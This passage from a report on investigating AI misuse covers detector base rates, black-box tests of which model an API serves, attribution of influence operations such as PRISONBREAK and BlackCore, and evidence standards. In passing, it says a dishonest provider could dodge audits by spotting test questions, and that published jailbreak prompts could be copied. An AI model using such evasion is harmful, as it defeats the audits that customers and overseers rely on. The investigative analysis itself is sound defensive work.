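- 19,900 items are genuine, and the detector flags 199 of them.
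- Of the 294 flagged items, 95 are synthetic, or about 32%.

In general, if p is the share of items that are synthetic, s the share of synthetic items the detector catches and f the share of genuine items it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged items that are synthetic = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

Replacing the 95% with BitMind's 58% for difficult images lowers the result to about 23%, and using its 24% for videos lowers it to about 11%.

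The share of flagged items that are actually synthetic depends heavily on where the items came from. If half of all the items tested were synthetic, 99% of the flagged ones would be synthetic. An investigator who tests a picture from an account already tied to a fraud therefore has much more reason to trust a flag than one who scans a whole social network, even with the same detector and score.

Test collections can hide this problem because fakes are often far more common in them than in ordinary material. Of the 100 images in *VendorBench-100*, 79 are fake, so a program that called every image fake would be 79% accurate. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore rank detectors by a measure that gives such a program no credit.

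A second detector with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. It would flag about 90 of the 95 synthetic items and only 2 of the 199 genuine ones, so about 98% of the items flagged by both would be synthetic. But detectors trained on similar material may misjudge the same pictures, in which case their agreement adds much less. Evidence of another kind, such as the original photograph or a leftover chatbot note, is usually a better check.

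### Testing which model an API serves

If a service is still online, an investigator can send it questions and compare its answers with those of a known model. Researchers have developed such tests mainly for customers who suspect they aren't getting the model they paid for. *KBF* (2026) explains that companies that resell access to AI models can save money by secretly sending requests to a cheaper one.

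*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes a reseller that replaces the model every time from one that does so only for some requests. If P is the pattern of answers from the promised model, R the pattern from the cheaper one and ε the share of requests that go to the cheaper one, the customer receives

(1 − ε)P + εR

When ε is 1, every answer comes from the wrong model, but when it is 0.1, only one in ten does, and no single answer reveals the substitution.

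*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for these partial substitutions that needs only the text of the answers. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the promised model had written it. An honest company may use unusual settings, such as a higher temperature, which makes a model's wording more random. These settings shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that are unusual for the promised model at any temperature.

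The researchers tried the test on 26 honest services offering one of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each service. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

The results are impressive for such a small substitution, but the base-rate problem applies too. If one service in 20 cheated in this way, and the test did no better than those two limits, about 34% of the services it flagged would be cheating.

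*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that a dishonest company could also avoid detection by recognising unusual test questions and sending only those to the model it promised. Tests with ordinary-looking questions are harder to evade.

Someone investigating misuse has a different problem, because the operator of a fraudulent chatbot usually doesn't claim to use a particular model. The investigator would have to compare the chatbot with several candidates, and might never have access to the right one. The operator's stored instructions could also change the answers far more than a temperature setting does. A scammer may also notice someone asking hundreds of questions. However, a chatbot that always uses one model should be easier to distinguish from the wrong candidates than a service that uses a substitute model for one answer in ten.

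To help identify the model behind the roleplay bot in KT Smart Translation, C4ADS could have compared the bot's answers with those of GPT-4 under similar instructions, but only while OpenAI still offered that version.

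## Naming the people behind an operation

Identifying a model rarely reveals the operator, because almost anyone can use the leading models. AI use alone doesn't distinguish one propaganda network from another either. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers networks of fake accounts run from countries including Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, and Meta found generative AI in every network.

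In February 2026, someone set up several websites to smear candidates from the left-wing party La France Insoumise before France's municipal elections. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, found images made with Google's Gemini on two of the sites. The images helped link the two sites, which also shared a server address and a registration date. But the images did not indicate who ran the sites.

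Other evidence is more useful for finding an operator. The most direct is account data, such as the email address, phone number or bank card that someone used to sign up, but platforms and AI providers hold most of it. Posting times can suggest where the operators work. A shared server or domain registration can link an operation to a company, and company records may then show who runs that company, as they did for the makers of the 007TG suite. A leaked document may name the operator. Occasionally, operators reveal themselves by showing that they knew about an event before the public did.

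Some of these clues are easy to fake. Meta removed a network built around the "International Burke Institute", which posed as an academic institute based in Israel. Meta investigated the network after OpenAI shared information, and traced it to people in Russia. An investigator who trusted the institute's description of itself would have wrongly attributed the network to Israel.

### The PRISONBREAK network

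In October 2025, Citizen Lab published its investigation of PRISONBREAK, its name for the network of fake X accounts calling for revolt in Iran. Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, co-wrote it. His team had found the first 37 accounts, and the investigation eventually confirmed 53.

The first 37 accounts posted at the same hours, through X's website rather than its phone app, and used identical strings of hashtags. None had a profile picture or biography that identified a real person. All were created in 2023 but had hardly posted before January 2025.

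Citizen Lab found much the same pattern in the larger network. About 99.5% of the posts came after January 2025, and at least 75% came from X's desktop site. Thirty of the 53 profile pictures hid all or part of the person's face. Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence that the accounts were fake and that a professional team had coordinated them.

That conclusion is convincing, but part of the evidence for it is circular. Linvill's team picked out the first accounts because they posted from desktops and had not posted before 2025, so it is no surprise that most of the network shared those traits.

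The email addresses are better evidence because they were not among the similarities the team started from. About half the accounts had registered with what appeared to be the same unusual email domain. X hides most of each address, so the researchers could see only the domain's first letter and apparent length, and together these matched none of the popular services they considered. The accounts probably shared a domain, but only X could confirm it.

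Posting times offered a clue to where the operators were. Activity rose from 6 a.m. UTC and fell after 3 p.m., which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in the UTC+3 time zone. Israel is in that zone in summer, along with much of the Middle East, Eastern Europe and East Africa. The hours may also reflect the audience, because anyone trying to reach Iranians would want to post during daytime in Iran. Citizen Lab analyzed only the hours. A breakdown by weekday might have been more informative, because the working week usually starts on Sunday in Israel and on Monday in the United States.

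Some of the network's videos showed clear signs of AI. In one, a person queueing at a cash machine blurred and changed shape. Another showed three Iranian singers performing a protest song with new lyrics that called for an uprising. One singer's neck tattoo was duplicated in one shot and missing in another. Nobody has publicly identified the model. *Incident 1221* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the systems behind the videos as unknown.

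### A video posted during an air strike

The best evidence about the operators comes from a single morning. On 23 June 2025, near the end of a twelve-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, which is notorious for its mistreatment of political prisoners. Human Rights Watch put the strikes between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. local time, based on satellite images, heat data, informed sources and early videos. Citizen Lab compared this with the times of posts on X:

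- At 11:52, an account in the network mentioned an explosion at the prison.
- At 12:05, another posted an AI-made video that claimed to show a strike on the prison's entrance.
- At 12:06, someone apparently outside the network posted the first seemingly genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers could find.
- From 12:36, accounts in the network told people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates.

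Several news organisations republished the AI-made video as real. BBC Persian later identified it as fabricated. Citizen Lab inferred from the timing that the operators had known about the strikes in advance and prepared for them.

The video appeared 48 minutes after the first reported strike, and 13 minutes after the network's first mention of an explosion. Operators without warning would have had to hear about the attack, make the video and post it in that time. This may have been possible, because AI tools available in mid-2025 could produce a short clip in minutes. The strikes also fell within the network's usual working hours, when people who had spent months posting against the Iranian government were probably at their desks. Citizen Lab accepts that a professional group could conceivably have worked this fast without advance notice, but considers foreknowledge more likely.

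The strength of this inference depends on how fast an unwarned team could work. Suppose a team with advance notice had an 80% chance of posting such a video during the strikes, and a team without notice had a 10% chance. The timing would then favour foreknowledge by 8 to 1, and someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely would now put the chance of foreknowledge at 8 ÷ 9, or about 89%. If the unwarned team's chance were 40%, the timing would favour foreknowledge by only 2 to 1, and the chance of foreknowledge would be about 67%. Nobody has measured these chances, though researchers could estimate the unwarned team's chance by timing experienced video editors as they make a similar clip.

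If the video correctly showed damage that nobody outside the Israeli military could have known about at 12:05, a fast reaction would not explain it. Citizen Lab does not report checking for this.

The network also posted at least nine images or videos of supposed explosions and unrest in Iran on 13 June, the day Israel began the war. This second coincidence makes foreknowledge more plausible, but Citizen Lab doesn't give exact times for the posts, and a busy team could have made them that day in response to the news.

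### Weighing three explanations

Citizen Lab used analysis of competing hypotheses, a method developed by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer, to judge who was responsible. The investigator lists the plausible explanations and the important evidence, then checks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks highest. Evidence in favour counts for less, because the same fact may fit several explanations. For example, the network's consistent use of Persian would fit any government that employs Persian speakers.

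The table simplifies the wording of Citizen Lab's own analysis. "Either" means that the evidence could fit the explanation or conflict with it.

| Evidence | Israeli government | US government | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge of Israeli military action | Fits | Either | Conflicts |
| Posts synchronised with Israeli military action | Fits | Either | Conflicts |
| Professional use of AI to make videos | Fits | Fits | Fits |
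| Consistent use of Persian | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Calls for an uprising in Iran | Fits | Fits | Either |
| Coordination with an openly pro-Israel account | Fits | Either | Conflicts |
| Activity began the day before Donald Trump's second inauguration | Fits | Either | Either |
| Posting times match a Middle Eastern working day | Fits | Either | Fits for some governments |
| Similar to campaigns that others had attributed to Israel | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
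| Israel's foreign minister reposted the Evin video an hour later | Fits | Either | Conflicts |
| Number of conflicts | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Citizen Lab considered it highly likely that the Israeli government was involved, either alone or through a contractor. It rated the likelihood of United States involvement as medium-high and that of any other government as low.

The rating for the United States is high because its government could have known about Israel's plans, had the technical ability and may have wanted the same outcome. The US had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites the day before the Evin strikes, and Trump had posted in support of regime change. Citizen Lab also notes, as a reason for doubt, that US officials appear not to have known beforehand about an Israeli attack on Hamas officials in Qatar that September.

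The analysis distinguishes Israel from a third country much better than it distinguishes Israel from the United States. Nothing in the table conflicts with an Israeli role, and the only item that conflicts with a US role is the network's similarity to campaigns that others had attributed to Israel. That similarity is weak evidence, because two allies could run similar campaigns against the same enemy, and the earlier attributions could be wrong.

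Citizen Lab writes that the posting times, the promotion of the pro-Israel account and the foreign minister's repost are inconsistent with US responsibility, but its table lists all three as evidence that could be consistent or inconsistent with it. If all three were inconsistent, four items would count against US responsibility, almost as many as against a third country's, and the medium-high rating would be hard to defend.

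Some of the evidence also overlaps. Citizen Lab inferred the operators' prior knowledge largely from the synchronised posts, so listing both as evidence counts the timing twice. In the illustration above, treating them as independent would turn odds of 8 to 1 into 64 to 1. The foreign minister's repost may also add little, since news organisations had taken the video for real too.

Citizen Lab has only medium confidence that the pro-Israel account was coordinating with the network. It could check 83 of the 163 accounts that had reposted one of that account's posts. Seventy looked like accounts that sell engagement, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK posts. But such sellers may have many customers, and two customers can use the same seller without knowing each other. The account's own behaviour is stronger evidence, because it posted an AI-made video of the prison on fire four minutes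 after the network posted its video of the strike.

The method can rank only the explanations investigators list. Citizen Lab considered whether a contractor working for Israel was responsible, but its table has no column for a private group acting alone, such as exiled opponents of the Iranian government. Such a group would have had the motive and the language skills, though probably not advance knowledge of the strikes.

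Citizen Lab says it cannot attribute the network conclusively because outside researchers lack identifying data that the platform holds. On 30 September 2025 it sent X a list of the accounts, and it had received no reply when it published. The report includes no Israeli response to its findings about the network, although Israel had publicly confirmed the strike on the prison.

Others have not always repeated the conclusion accurately. The AI Incident Database says the researchers assessed Israeli involvement "with medium confidence", but Citizen Lab used that phrase for the link with the pro-Israel account.

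### The GoLaxy documents

A leak can give investigators a name at the start. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that openly offered to analyse public opinion for government agencies. In the documents, the company claimed it could also shape opinion on the Chinese government's behalf. Its system would collect people's social media posts, profile each person and use AI to write messages suited to them, which fake accounts would deliver. The files also included profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress.

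GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any election-related work. It said its products relied mainly on openly available data and that it did not specially collect data on US officials.

If the documents are genuine, they identify the company far more directly than posting times or email domains could. But they are weaker evidence of what it did. A company may exaggerate in material meant for customers, and a profile of a politician does not show that anyone sent that politician a message. The evidence of AI use has the same weakness, because it comes from GoLaxy's description of its own system. Investigators would need to match the documents with real accounts and posts to confirm that the company had run a campaign.

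### BlackCore in Angola and France

Investigators were able to name the people behind an operation in the case of BlackCore, an Israeli company that sells influence operations. Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) describes a training programme for government employees in Angola that included launching a supervised influence operation.

Antipov (2026) summarises the evidence in *Фейки, боты и «правильные» комментарии. BlackCore превратила информационные операции в B2B-сервис*. The course began on 19 January 2026 and lasted more than 14 weeks. It centred on a fictional news page called Agita News. A spreadsheet recorded the date and link of each post, the Facebook groups that would receive it and the fake persona involved. Citizen Lab compared an internal report with accounts and pages that had existed online, and judged it very likely that the programme had taken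 place. It confirmed with high confidence that two of the five personas named in the spreadsheet were fake. One Agita News post drew nearly 200,000 views.

A spreadsheet that matches real posts is better evidence than a sales brochure, because it shows that somebody did the work. According to Maka Angola's *Angola’s “fake news” law reveals a fear of the truth* (2026), Viginum had also identified 48 suspicious Facebook accounts that promoted the Angolan government and ruling party, some with AI-generated images, and had found the web address angola-plan.blackcore.online. Normally only someone who controls blackcore.online can create an address under it, so the address links BlackCore to Angola without relying on the internal report. It doesn't prove that the company ran the 48 accounts.

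Citizen Lab could not establish who worked for BlackCore or who took the course, and it could not directly confirm that the training had happened. It also could not reach the company. TRT World reports that BlackCore removed its online presence after questions from Reuters.

Viginum describes BlackCore as an entity without legal status, so company records were less help than they had been with 007TG. According to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, the newspapers Libération and Haaretz linked BlackCore to two Israeli companies.

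The evidence that BlackCore ran the French smear campaign is less direct. Viginum found Hebrew characters in one website's data, a TikTok account located in Israel, and similarities between the campaign and BlackCore's methods. Operators could have faked the characters and the location, as the Burke Institute's false Israeli identity shows. In a heading, Viginum calls an Israeli company "probably" the source of the campaigns, but it also says it cannot determine the operators' exact role. IRIS (2026), a publication from a French foreign policy institute, reports more cautiously that Viginum thought the campaign might share features with BlackCore's activity. Viginum did not establish who ordered the campaign.

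Meta may have seen more of BlackCore's work. In August 2026, it reported removing 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts from a network run from Israel, probably for several clients. The network's targets included Angola and the French municipal elections. Its operators used an AI platform's API to mass-produce comments that fitted the posts they appeared under. Meta did not name the company or the AI platform, but Citizen Lab thinks the network was probably BlackCore's.

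If Citizen Lab is right, this is the strongest evidence that BlackCore used AI, because Meta could examine the accounts from inside its platform. Citizen Lab's own evidence from Angola is more limited. The lab judged that some of the fake profiles probably had AI-generated faces.

### How firmly each investigation names an operator

| Case | Main evidence about the operator | Who it points to | How firmly | Evidence of AI use |
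|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISONBREAK | Timing of posts and patterns across accounts | The Israeli government or its contractor | The likeliest of three explanations, but not conclusive | Visible errors in several videos; model unknown |
| GoLaxy | Internal documents | GoLaxy | The documents name the company, which disputes the account | The company's description of its system |
| BlackCore in Angola | Internal report matched with real accounts, and a web address | BlackCore and Angolan government employees | Very likely | Some faces probably AI-generated |
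| French smear campaign | Shared server, Hebrew characters and similar methods | BlackCore | Probable, with the operators' exact role unknown | Gemini images on two websites |

The attribution to a company is strongest in the Angolan case, because the internal report and the online evidence support each other. In the PRISONBREAK case, researchers documented the operation in great detail but had no document or company name to connect it to, so they had to infer who was behind it from who could have known about the strikes. The model is best identified in the French case, but the attribution there is weaker than in the Angolan case, where nobody has named the model.

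## What counts as proof

People who act on a finding about AI misuse need different degrees of certainty, depending on what they are deciding. Citizen Lab thought it very likely that BlackCore had trained government employees in Angola, which was enough for a research report. A criminal court would need more certainty. It would also need a defendant, and Citizen Lab could not establish who worked for BlackCore.

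| Outcome | Who decides | How certain they must be | When the accused can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication by a careful lab | The researchers, sometimes after a second lab's check | No fixed standard; the lab states how confident it is | Usually before publication |
| Action by a provider, such as closing an account | The company's staff | Whatever the company considers enough under its terms of use | Usually afterwards, by appealing to the company |
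| Addition to a government list, such as the US Entity List | Officials from several departments | Reasonable cause to believe, with specific facts to support it | Usually afterwards, by asking for removal |
| Civil judgment | A judge or jury | More likely than not, for most claims | Before the judgment |
| Criminal conviction | Usually a jury | Beyond reasonable doubt | Before the verdict |

Exporters need a licence to send US goods and technology to foreign parties on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. Officials can add a company if it poses a significant risk to US security or foreign policy, without proving that it carried out a particular attack. Prosecutors have to prove every element of a specific crime, usually including intent.

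A simple model explains why the standards differ. Let p be the probability that the accused is responsible, W the harm of acting against an innocent party, and M the harm of leaving a guilty one alone. Acting does less harm on average than doing nothing when

p > W ÷ (W + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the usual civil standard. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. At that ratio, with W ten times M, the threshold rises to about 91%. A provider that thought wrongly closing an account was only a quarter as bad as leaving a scammer with one would act at 20%. Courts don't calculate verdicts this way, and US judges generally avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt. But the model shows why a ban alone is weak evidence of guilt, because a sensible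 provider may close accounts whose owners are probably innocent.

### Making a finding checkable

Investigators can't always know which of these standards their work will have to meet. A United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar used online material in its reports, and The Gambia later relied on those reports when it sued Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, give this example in their *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), the best-known guide to collecting such material.

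The Protocol covers open-source information, meaning anything a member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. The scam software C4ADS downloaded and the advertising data AP analysed fit this definition. GoLaxy's internal documents and the contents of a victim's phone do not, so investigators need other guidance for them.

*Berkeley Protocol* (Fortuna, 2025) lists the protocol's six phases as online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. For the fake letting agency described earlier, an investigator would find the website, decide whether it was worth pursuing, copy its pages and a conversation with Clara, store the copies safely, check that they were authentic, and then look for links to other frauds.

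**Preserved originals** matter because operators can delete a website overnight. Investigators can check whether a saved copy has been altered by using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. In *Evidence chain holds up in court*, a guide on a personal website, moonligh7er recommends calculating the hash as soon as the file arrives, locking the original away and analysing only copies.

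A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since it was hashed. It doesn't show that the file was genuine, since a dishonest investigator could forge a chatbot conversation and then hash it. A second person can reduce that risk by questioning the same chatbot from another computer while the chatbot is still online.

The chain of custody, a record of who handled the evidence, lets a court question each person about what they did. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* notes that the International Criminal Court's technical protocol requires this record in chronological order, along with the identity of the source.

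Not every investigator needs to go that far. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol* acknowledges that its requirements may be stricter than those of journalism or human rights advocacy. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) calls a formal preservation system a reasonable demand on a war-crimes investigator but not on a reporter with a deadline. This is a fair objection to requiring a full custody log, but calculating a hash takes seconds, and a reporter can't do it after the original has disappeared.

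Files are only part of a finding, and investigators can also help others check their reasoning. They can publish indicators, such as server addresses, domain names and the hashes of malicious files, so that others can search their own records for them. They can ask a second lab to test the method, as Amnesty did with Citizen Lab. They can also give the accused a chance to reply, which may reveal an innocent explanation.

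Many investigators state a confidence level, usually low, medium or high. These words have no agreed numerical meaning, so one lab's "high" may be another's "medium". Confidence levels are most useful when a lab gives one for each claim. In the PRISONBREAK case, Citizen Lab had high confidence that the accounts were fake but only medium confidence that a pro-Israel account was coordinating with them.

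### How US courts admit technical evidence

In a US court, a lab's published report is usually hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers as true. So the investigator normally has to testify and answer the other side's questions.

A party that offers a file as evidence must first show that it is authentic. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that the file is what the party claims. Rule 902(14) allows a qualified person to certify a copy, typically by its hash, instead of testifying in court.

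Expert opinions face a stricter test. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. A judge can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often its results are wrong, what standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it.

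Rule 702 now sets out what the party calling the expert must show. It must be more likely than not that the testimony:

- will help the judge or jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- applies those methods reliably to the case.

Many courts had left these requirements for the jury to weigh, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules. A 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule's text. The standard determines whether the jury can hear the opinion, which the jury may still reject.

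Pindrop's 99% finding about the Biden robocall could have been hard to defend under this rule, because the company's published account gave no error rate. That rate would also need to come from material similar to the evidence in the case. Experts' own use of AI can cause trouble too. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report.

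Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but it may not apply when someone offers an AI system's output without an expert. For example, a technician could run a facial recognition program and report its result without knowing how the program works. The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The original version, described in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. It exempted basic scientific instruments.

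The committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026, the committee revised the draft to cover only AI. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced its answer, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate.

The revised draft was still a proposal in late 2026. The committee chose not to publish it for comment, and in September its parent body, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), listed it as under continued consideration. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, an October symposium was to examine whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching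 toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The disagreement is partly about whether the gap exists. The US Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs (Williams, 2026, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Others worried the new rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that the current rules already allow this (Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

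The law professor Jeffrey Bellin agrees that there is a gap but would close it differently. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No rule squarely prevents this testimony. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that a court could admit them only under an exception. This would affect C4ADS's finding that KT's chatbot used GPT-4, because the finding relied on the chatbot's own answer. Treating that answer as hearsay seems sensible, since nobody could cross-examine the chatbot.

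The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. A party that challenged an item as AI-made would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Independent investigators could help with both steps, for instance by finding a watermark in a fake or producing an original they had preserved and hashed. The draft would also stop an operator from discrediting genuine evidence merely by calling it a deepfake.

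The committee saw little need to act yet. Only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026). But a fake that fooled everyone would not have been challenged, so it would not appear in that count. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) points out that the evidence rules assume people can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or at least recognise when they can't.

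### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, "a new type of ransomware" that used AI to carry out attacks. The program sent fixed instructions to a freely available language model, which wrote scripts for the program to run. PromptLock could copy and encrypt a victim's files. It might also have been meant to destroy them, but that feature seemed unfinished.

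Researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering built PromptLock, which they called Ransomware 3.0, to show that a language model could run an entire ransomware attack. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the confusion arose after they uploaded it to VirusTotal, the file-checking service. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that the program would not work outside a laboratory.

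NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* dates ESET's discovery of the ransomware's origin to two days after the company's announcement. ESET added a correction to its article on 3 September, a week after the announcement. It acknowledged that the university's prototype closely resembled the files it had found, but insisted that "our findings remain valid".

ESET was right about much of what it could see in the PromptLock files. They contained instructions for a language model, and the program could use the model's replies to attack a computer. ESET also called PromptLock a proof of concept in its first announcement, so it did not simply mistake a prototype for a finished criminal tool.

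ESET could not tell from the files who had written them, why, or whether anyone intended to use them. A note inside the program naming the university might have prevented the confusion, although a criminal could have added the same note. ESET could have said that it did not know the maker's purpose. Instead, it followed the phrase "proof of concept" with a warning that the threat was "very real", which many readers would have taken to mean that criminals were behind the program.

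Some press coverage omitted the caveat. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* credited "hackers" with finding a practical use for locally run AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *First AI-Powered Ransomware* later carried an update identifying the ransomware as the university's prototype, and the OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) recorded that it had caused no actual harm.

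ESET's claim that PromptLock was the first known AI-powered ransomware was soon outdated. In September, SentinelLABS described MalTerminal, which could also produce ransomware and was probably older. The claim was reasonable when ESET made it, but it depended on what other researchers had published by then.

### The dispute over Anthropic's report

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how hackers had used its Claude Code agent to break into organisations. According to the summary in SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic also said that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

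The report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others look for the same attackers. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised this omission in CyberScoop and added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". An article reposted by Nspirement explains that, as a result, other organisations could not check whether the same hackers had attacked them. It contrasts the report with a warning about Chinese espionage in which the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners included detailed indicators.

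Other critics doubted the 80% to 90% figure (PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*). The AI scientist Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence (The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*). Anthropic's commercial interests are a good reason to want outside checks, but they don't show that any of its claims are false.

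Indicators would have helped with some claims much more than others.

| Anthropic's claim | What could confirm it | How far published indicators would help |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers targeted about 30 organisations | The organisations' own records | A great deal, if the organisations searched their records and reported what they found |
| AI did 80% to 90% of the work | Anthropic's records of the hackers' requests and Claude's actions | Hardly at all |
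| A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | Similarities with the servers, tools and targets of known groups | Partly |

The 80% to 90% figure is the hardest to check because it also depends on how someone measures the work. If a person spends five minutes choosing a target and Claude then runs a thousand commands, Claude has done nearly all the work by number of steps, but the person has made the most important decision. An outside auditor would need Anthropic's records and its definition of the work to test the figure.

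There are reasons to withhold indicators, at least for a time. Some indicators could identify victims. SC Media notes that victims may need to finish their own investigations before they speak, and that government agencies have to coordinate before publicly naming an attacker. If hackers use tools that anyone can download, defenders who search for the tools' hashes may mostly find legitimate security testers. Commenters on Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) debated whether defenders should have received more information.

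These reasons justify withholding some details, but they don't explain why nobody outside Anthropic could check the rest. Server addresses can be useful even when the tools are common, and Anthropic could have let another lab examine its evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion. Without such a check, the report is good evidence of what Anthropic concluded from its records, but readers have to take those conclusions on trust. Later threat reports from providers have the same problem.

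### Publishing evidence without helping operators

Investigators also risk teaching operators what gave them away. NSO Group apparently changed its servers in only about a month, and people who misuse AI may be able to adapt even faster. The operators of a propaganda site can start removing leftover chatbot text the same day, and a malware developer who learns that researchers search for access keys can hide the keys.

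Some details help defenders more than they help operators. An operator already knows a server's address and will probably abandon the server once a report names it, but victims can still search their old records for the address. Publishing the exact rule used to find the server is riskier, because the operator can design the next server to avoid it. Publishing prompts that got around a model's safety rules is riskier still, because other people could copy them. Investigators can reasonably publish addresses and file hashes while showing the detection rule and the full prompts only to a second lab.

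An investigator can also publish the hash of a withheld file and release the file later. If the released file's hash matches the published one, readers will know that the investigator had that exact file when the hash was published. They still can't judge the evidence until they see the file.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The New York University team recognised its own work because ESET had described PromptLock in detail, and ESET corrected its article within a week. If ESET had announced only that it had found AI-powered ransomware, the researchers might never have realised that it was theirs.

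## What investigators cannot see

A provider's records can often confirm what outside investigators can only infer. In one case, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, sent ChatGPT a single request and got back seven short posts, six of which appeared on X under different accounts. To readers on X, they would have looked like separate remarks by six people, but OpenAI could see that they all came from one user's request.

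### What the records hold

The most revealing records are the prompts, which include everything users type or upload. People who hide their identity from the public may be open with a chatbot. A worker in the Cambodian gang behind the Indonesian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.

The language of a prompt can also reveal what the output hides. Another group of ChatGPT users drafted English emails to American officials and policy analysts in the name of Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly a Hong Kong company. Recipients would have seen only the English, but the users wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland, whereas Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones. OpenAI also noted that they mostly worked mainland business hours, which adds little because Hong Kong is in the same time zone.

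Account and payment records can link users who seem unrelated, such as through a shared bank card or internet address. But they can point to the wrong person. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who followed the billing records for that key would have reached the company it was stolen from. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes verifying who is behind an account as a classic challenge of the spyware industry.

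Timing and volume can expose misuse that no single request would. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, allegedly for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 each. Any one request could have looked ordinary. Alibaba did not immediately comment, and outsiders can't test the attribution without the records.

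### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Outsiders see these records mainly through the providers' own threat reports. Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts the cases into seven areas of harm: hacking, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, dangerous uses of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so the number of cases does not show how common each kind of misuse is.

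The surveillance cases involve a commercial vendor and operators working for, or apparently aligned with, the Chinese, Iranian and Malian states. The table includes three of these cases and two influence operations.

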